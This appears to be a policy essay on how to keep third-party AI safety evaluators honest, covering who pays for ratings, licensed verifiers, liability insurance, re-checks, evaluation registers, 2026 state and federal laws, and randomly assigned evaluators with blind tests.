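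In finance, rated firms still pay for their own ratings despite decades of criticism. Chaigneau and Sahuguet (2026), in *The Design and Business Models of Financial Ratings*, offer an explanation that doesn't depend on firms wanting lenient ratings. In their model, a rating agency can learn about a firm's underlying quality and about how hard its insiders have worked to improve it. Investors pay for information on quality because it helps them trade. They can roughly predict how hard the insiders will work, so evidence about effort adds little to their estimate of the firm's value. Insiders will pay for a rating that also reflects their effort, because it lets them sell their shares at a higher price.

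Suppose a founder who owns all of a company can spend $6 million on work that will add $10 million to its value in a few years. There is a 50% chance that the founder will have to sell before then. If the sale price doesn't reflect the work, the founder can expect only $5 million back and won't do the work. If a rating makes the price rise by the full $10 million, the founder gets $10 million either way and does the work.

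The rating must cover underlying quality as well as effort, or investors would ignore it and the price wouldn't move. In the model, agencies sell to firms when shares are hard to trade, when insiders expect to leave soon, or when insiders own a large stake, and to investors when the opposite holds. Chaigneau and Sahuguet find that the mere threat of a new competitor can lead an agency to change its rating in a way that reduces insiders' effort. In a version about credit ratings, they conclude that forcing investors to pay would give managers less reason to make their company more creditworthy, a drawback that earlier studies missed.

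A developer might pay for a safety rating that gives it credit for better safeguards, while a bank might pay only to learn whether the model suits its own work. Making users pay could therefore weaken developers' incentive to improve their safeguards. This concerns only what a rating measures, and an evaluator paid by the developer it rates might still soften its findings. A pooled fund could reduce that risk and keep most of the benefit of having developers pay, because they would still fund ratings of their safety work but someone else would choose the evaluator.

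### State evaluators

A government can require access by law, so its own evaluator doesn't have to please a developer to get access to its next model. It can also make the industry pay for evaluations. Since 1992, American drug companies have paid fees towards the Food and Drug Administration's review of their products, but the agency decides whether a drug may be sold. An agency that relies on fees may still want the industry to keep submitting products.

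State evaluators still face political pressure, and budget cuts and limits on public salaries could drive their best staff to the companies they test. Kalkar and colleagues suggest it may be wise to protect the body that oversees evaluators from these pressures, perhaps by keeping it outside government.

### Licensed verifiers that compete for developers

Gillian Hadfield of Johns Hopkins University developed regulatory markets, a scheme in which developers must buy oversight from private regulators licensed by the government. In a statement published by Fathom, which campaigns for the idea, Hadfield says the government would set safety outcomes and licensed experts would verify whether companies meet them. Supporters argue that legislators know too little about frontier AI to write detailed rules, and that such rules would soon be out of date. They think private verifiers are closer to the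 technology and that competition would push them to keep improving their standards.

The licence gives verifiers something more to lose. If the evaluator in the earlier example, with its 3% chance of being caught, also stood to lose a licence worth $30 million, its expected loss would rise from $1.35 million to $2.25 million, more than the $2 million it could gain by softening a finding. But if regulators revoked the licence in only half of proven cases, the expected loss would be $1.8 million, and softening would again be profitable. The scheme therefore depends on a government that knows enough to catch bad verifiers and is willing to close them down, but part of the reason for the scheme is that governments know too little.

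Some versions would weaken these incentives further. An Ohio bill would license verifiers for whatever risks they chose to assess, so a developer could look for one that tested only the developer's strengths. A federal discussion draft, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, would have protected verifiers from lawsuits except for wilful misconduct, so a verifier that carelessly missed a danger would have faced little legal risk.

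### Insurers that pay when a model does harm

Weil wants to require developers to carry liability insurance, so that insurers stake their own capital on their risk estimates. Suppose a model has a 1% chance each year of causing $1 billion of damage. An insurer that covers this loss must charge at least $10 million a year to break even. If it estimates the risk at 0.1% and charges $1 million, it will lose $9 million a year on average, even if no one finds out why its estimate was wrong. If it estimates the risk at 2% and charges $20 million, a rival can undercut it. Insurers therefore have a reason to avoid both underestimating and overestimating risk, which few of the other arrangements give an evaluator.

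A developer could shop for the cheapest policy, and the lowest quote would tend to come from the insurer that had underestimated the risk most. Shopping for ratings misleads readers in much the same way. But that insurer would lose money from its mistake, and experienced insurers would raise their quotes to allow for this.

The discipline is weaker for rare disasters. If a disaster had a 1% chance of happening each year, an insurer that charged far too little to cover it would still have a 95% chance of seeing no claim for five years, during which its managers might collect bonuses and move on. An insurer also can't lose more than it owns. If the disaster did $100 billion of damage and the insurer had $5 billion, the risk would cost the insurer an average of $50 million a year and everyone else $950 million. The insurer would have little reason to study whether a disaster would do $10 billion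 or $100 billion of damage.

Koivula and Tlaie would like insurers to offer cheaper cover to developers that undergo credible evaluations, but they acknowledge that systemic and global risks make this hard. They also say it would need strong liability laws, because an insurer pays only for harm that its customer is legally responsible for. Insurers might not publish what they learn, since a good estimate of a model's risk gives them an advantage over competitors. A law could require them to disclose the premium and the amount covered, which would give readers a rough rating backed by the insurer's own money.

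### Re-checks and a register of evaluations

Re-checks change evaluators' incentives by making faulty work more likely to be discovered. Kalkar and colleagues propose that the overseeing body examine a mix of randomly chosen evaluations, high-stakes evaluations, and those that have drawn credible complaints. It would accept each evaluation, require corrections, or find it materially deficient. If an evaluator's conclusions lacked support, it would have to pay for any new analysis needed, and serious or repeated faults would disqualify it from new work. Money for repeat tests would come from a reserve that neither the funders nor the original evaluator could block.

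Evaluators may start reporting what they expect the re-checker to find. If the overseer treats every disagreement as an error, an evaluator that notices something new will hesitate to report it. The overseer can reduce this risk by judging whether the evaluator's evidence supports its conclusion, rather than whether that conclusion matches the re-checker's.

Registration deals with evaluations that never reach the public. An evaluator would record its questions and methods before testing and justify any later changes. Its report would separate the planned tests from anything it looked into afterwards, as Kalkar and colleagues propose. They would also require a public statement for each evaluation, giving the overall result and its limits, while the full report went to the developer and the overseer.

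This would make ratings shopping much less useful. Suppose a developer approaches three equally accurate evaluators, and the first two flag its model before the third passes it. Using the numbers from the earlier example, a reader who saw only the pass would put the chance that the model is dangerous at 2.7%, while one who saw all three verdicts would put it at 69%, because the pass cancels out one flag and leaves the other.

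Developers might respond to a register by trying out evaluators informally before registering anything, insisting on plans vague enough to fit any outcome, or ordering fewer evaluations. A register works best if the law requires a certain number of evaluations and counts preliminary testing as the start of one. The register should also list cancelled evaluations, with the date of cancellation, because otherwise a developer could hide bad results by stopping an evaluation as soon as they appeared.

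### What the law requires

So far, legislators have mostly left the choice of evaluator to the company being rated.

| Measure | Status | Who selects and pays | Publication of findings |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 813 | Signed September 9, 2026 | The developer may choose and pay an IVO, or do without one | No duty |
| California AB 1405 | Signed September 2026, with registration from 2029 | The audited company may pay | The report goes to that company |
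| Illinois SB 315 | Enacted July 2026, with audits from 2028 | The developer does both | Required in some form |
| Connecticut pilot | Enacted May 2026, due to begin in July 2027 | Typically the developer, from up to five approved IVOs | None mentioned in the state's summary |
| Federal FRONTIER AI Act | Bill introduced July 2026 | The developer would hire a licensed IVO | IVOs would report to federal overseers |
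| EU code of practice | Voluntary code, 2025 | The developer that signs it appoints the evaluator | Summaries, where needed to deal with risk |
| White House accord | Voluntary, September 2026 | In practice, the developer | Depends on each contract |

In California, SB 813 passed the Assembly by 67 votes to 6 and the Senate by 39 to 0, according to LegiScan's *CA SB813* (2026). The final text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), gives a state agency until January 1, 2028 to set the criteria for becoming an independent verification organization (IVO). Developers don't have to hire an IVO. An IVO may accept payment at market rates from a company it assesses, but the payment can't depend on the result. Each IVO must report yearly on its methods and on any changes in its funding that affect its independence, and must describe what it redacts from that report, but it doesn't have to publish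 its findings about any model.

Weil wrote that the bill had failed, but he was describing a version that would have shielded certified developers from lawsuits. Under the version that became law, an audit carried out to a recognised standard is relevant in court but doesn't settle the case. Developers therefore still have a reason to want a favourable audit.

AB 1405 regulates people who audit AI systems for compliance with California law. An earlier version of the text, included in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), would have barred auditors from taking a job with a company for 12 months after auditing it. The final law only bars them from seeking or accepting one during the audit, so an auditor could accept a developer's offer as soon as the audit ends. Auditors also can't assess their own earlier work, and their reports must describe any important gaps in the evidence they could see. Licensed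 accountants can follow their profession's rules on independence instead.

Illinois has the strongest requirement in force. Large frontier developers must hire an independent auditor every year, starting in 2028 or 90 days after they first qualify as large, whichever is later, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements*, written before the governor signed the bill, says the auditor may have no financial interest in the developer beyond its fee, and the fee can't depend on the result. The auditor must also get access to the material it reasonably needs. LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026) lists rules on publishing the results.

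The Illinois auditor checks whether a developer obeys the law and has adequate internal controls for doing so. This includes following the developer's own safety policy. A developer with an undemanding policy could pass every year, and readers could easily take the pass to mean that its models were safe.

Connecticut's pilot lets the state's consumer protection department approve up to five independent verification organisations (IVOs). It starts on July 1, 2027, according to BABL AI, which sells audits. Sources disagree about which act created the pilot. Fathom places it in HB 5222, while the Connecticut General Assembly (2026) describes a similar pilot in its analysis of SB 5. SB 5 also calls for a review of how well the programme works.

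The FRONTIER AI Act would go further than any state has. It would require the largest developers to be assessed every six months by independent verification organizations (IVOs) licensed through the Department of Commerce. It was still a bill when Kalkar and colleagues surveyed the legislation in October 2026.

The European Union's code of practice is one way for developers to show that they comply with the EU's binding AI Act. A developer that signs the code agrees to outside evaluation of its riskiest models, unless a model is similar to one already shown to be safe or no qualified evaluator can be found. The White House accord has no legal force. OpenAI, for one, chose its own assessors, and its contract with each one determines what that assessor can publish.

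California and Illinois both ban fees that depend on the result. This stops a developer from paying more for a pass, but the developer can still hire someone else next year.

### Random assignment with a fixed fee and re-checks

The Gujarat experiment combined random assignment, a flat fee from a central pool and surprise re-checks. Suppose a similar scheme covered five AI developers, each releasing a major model every two months, which Kalkar and colleagues give as the average for leading laboratories. For each of the resulting 30 models a year, a fund picks an evaluator at random from a list of qualified teams and pays it $2 million. The fund also selects 20% of the finished evaluations at random, six a year, and pays a second team the same fee to re-check each one. The total is $72 million a year, or $14.4 million per developer, towards the lower end of the contribution Koivula and Tlaie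 propose for each company.

Under random assignment, the developer can no longer reward leniency with the next contract. It might still offer the evaluator a job or other work later, worth, say, $1 million. The expected loss from softening a finding was $1.35 million even before re-checks, so the evaluator now does better to stay honest. If the later work were worth $3 million, random assignment wouldn't be enough.

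Re-checks can make the expected loss from softening a finding larger than the $3 million offer, but only if the penalty is severe enough. Suppose the second team reads the original logs, repeats the most important tests, and catches a softened finding half the time. If one evaluation in five is re-checked, this adds a 10% chance of discovery. If a team caught this way gets no work for two years, it loses $8.55 million of future surplus, and the total expected loss from softening rises to about $2.2 million, which is still less than the offer. If it loses its whole reputation and never works again, the expected loss is about $5.7 million, which is more than the offer.

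That penalty may not be credible, because there are so few evaluators. Suppose only six teams are qualified and each can do six jobs a year, just enough for the 30 evaluations and six re-checks. If the fund expelled one team, the other five could do only 30 of the 36 jobs. The fund would therefore be tempted to forgive a serious fault or drop the re-checks, and the teams would know this.

Conflicts of interest also make the random draw more predictable. If two of the six teams have a conflict with a particular developer, only four can evaluate its models, and each will do so one and a half times a year on average. The developer will soon know all four well. Only three teams could re-check a given report, and each could expect its own work to be re-checked before long by the team it was checking. For a specialised risk such as biological weapons, there might be only two qualified teams, and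 a single conflict would leave only one.

Re-checks would also be slow to identify a sincerely lenient evaluator. At the error rates in the earlier table, an accurate second team whose errors were independent of the first team's would flag about 12% of the models an accurate evaluator had passed and 21% of those a lenient one had passed. Having a good chance of detecting that difference would require around 140 re-checked passes from one team. With six re-checks a year spread over six teams, collecting that many would take more than a century.

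Blind tests with known answers would be much faster. Forensic laboratories sometimes mix simulated cases into their staff's ordinary work, and Kalkar and colleagues suggest doing the same with AI evaluators. If a team received ten models with planted dangerous faults, an accurate evaluator would flag at least seven about 99% of the time, compared with about 5% for a lenient one. Preparing ten realistic frontier models would be expensive, but the fund could plant faults in smaller pieces of the work, such as a safeguard with a known hole or a set of logs that includes hidden misbehaviour.

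A fixed fee gives a team a reason to finish early, because the team keeps the money it saves. The Hugging Face investigators learned some of their most important facts on a third visit, which a team on a flat fee would have had to pay for itself. The fund could set aside money for extensions and approve them whenever an evaluator documented a reason to continue. The fund would also need to watch for developers that delayed giving records to stricter teams. An evaluator could log each request and report that it had insufficient evidence. Kalkar and colleagues would let an independent arbitrator make a binding decision about access.

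The shortage of evaluators should ease if the fund also pays to train new ones, but that will take years. Until then, random assignment would be most practical for risks that several teams can already test, such as hacking. State institutes could do the re-checks, so that private teams would have more time for first evaluations and would no longer have to judge one another.
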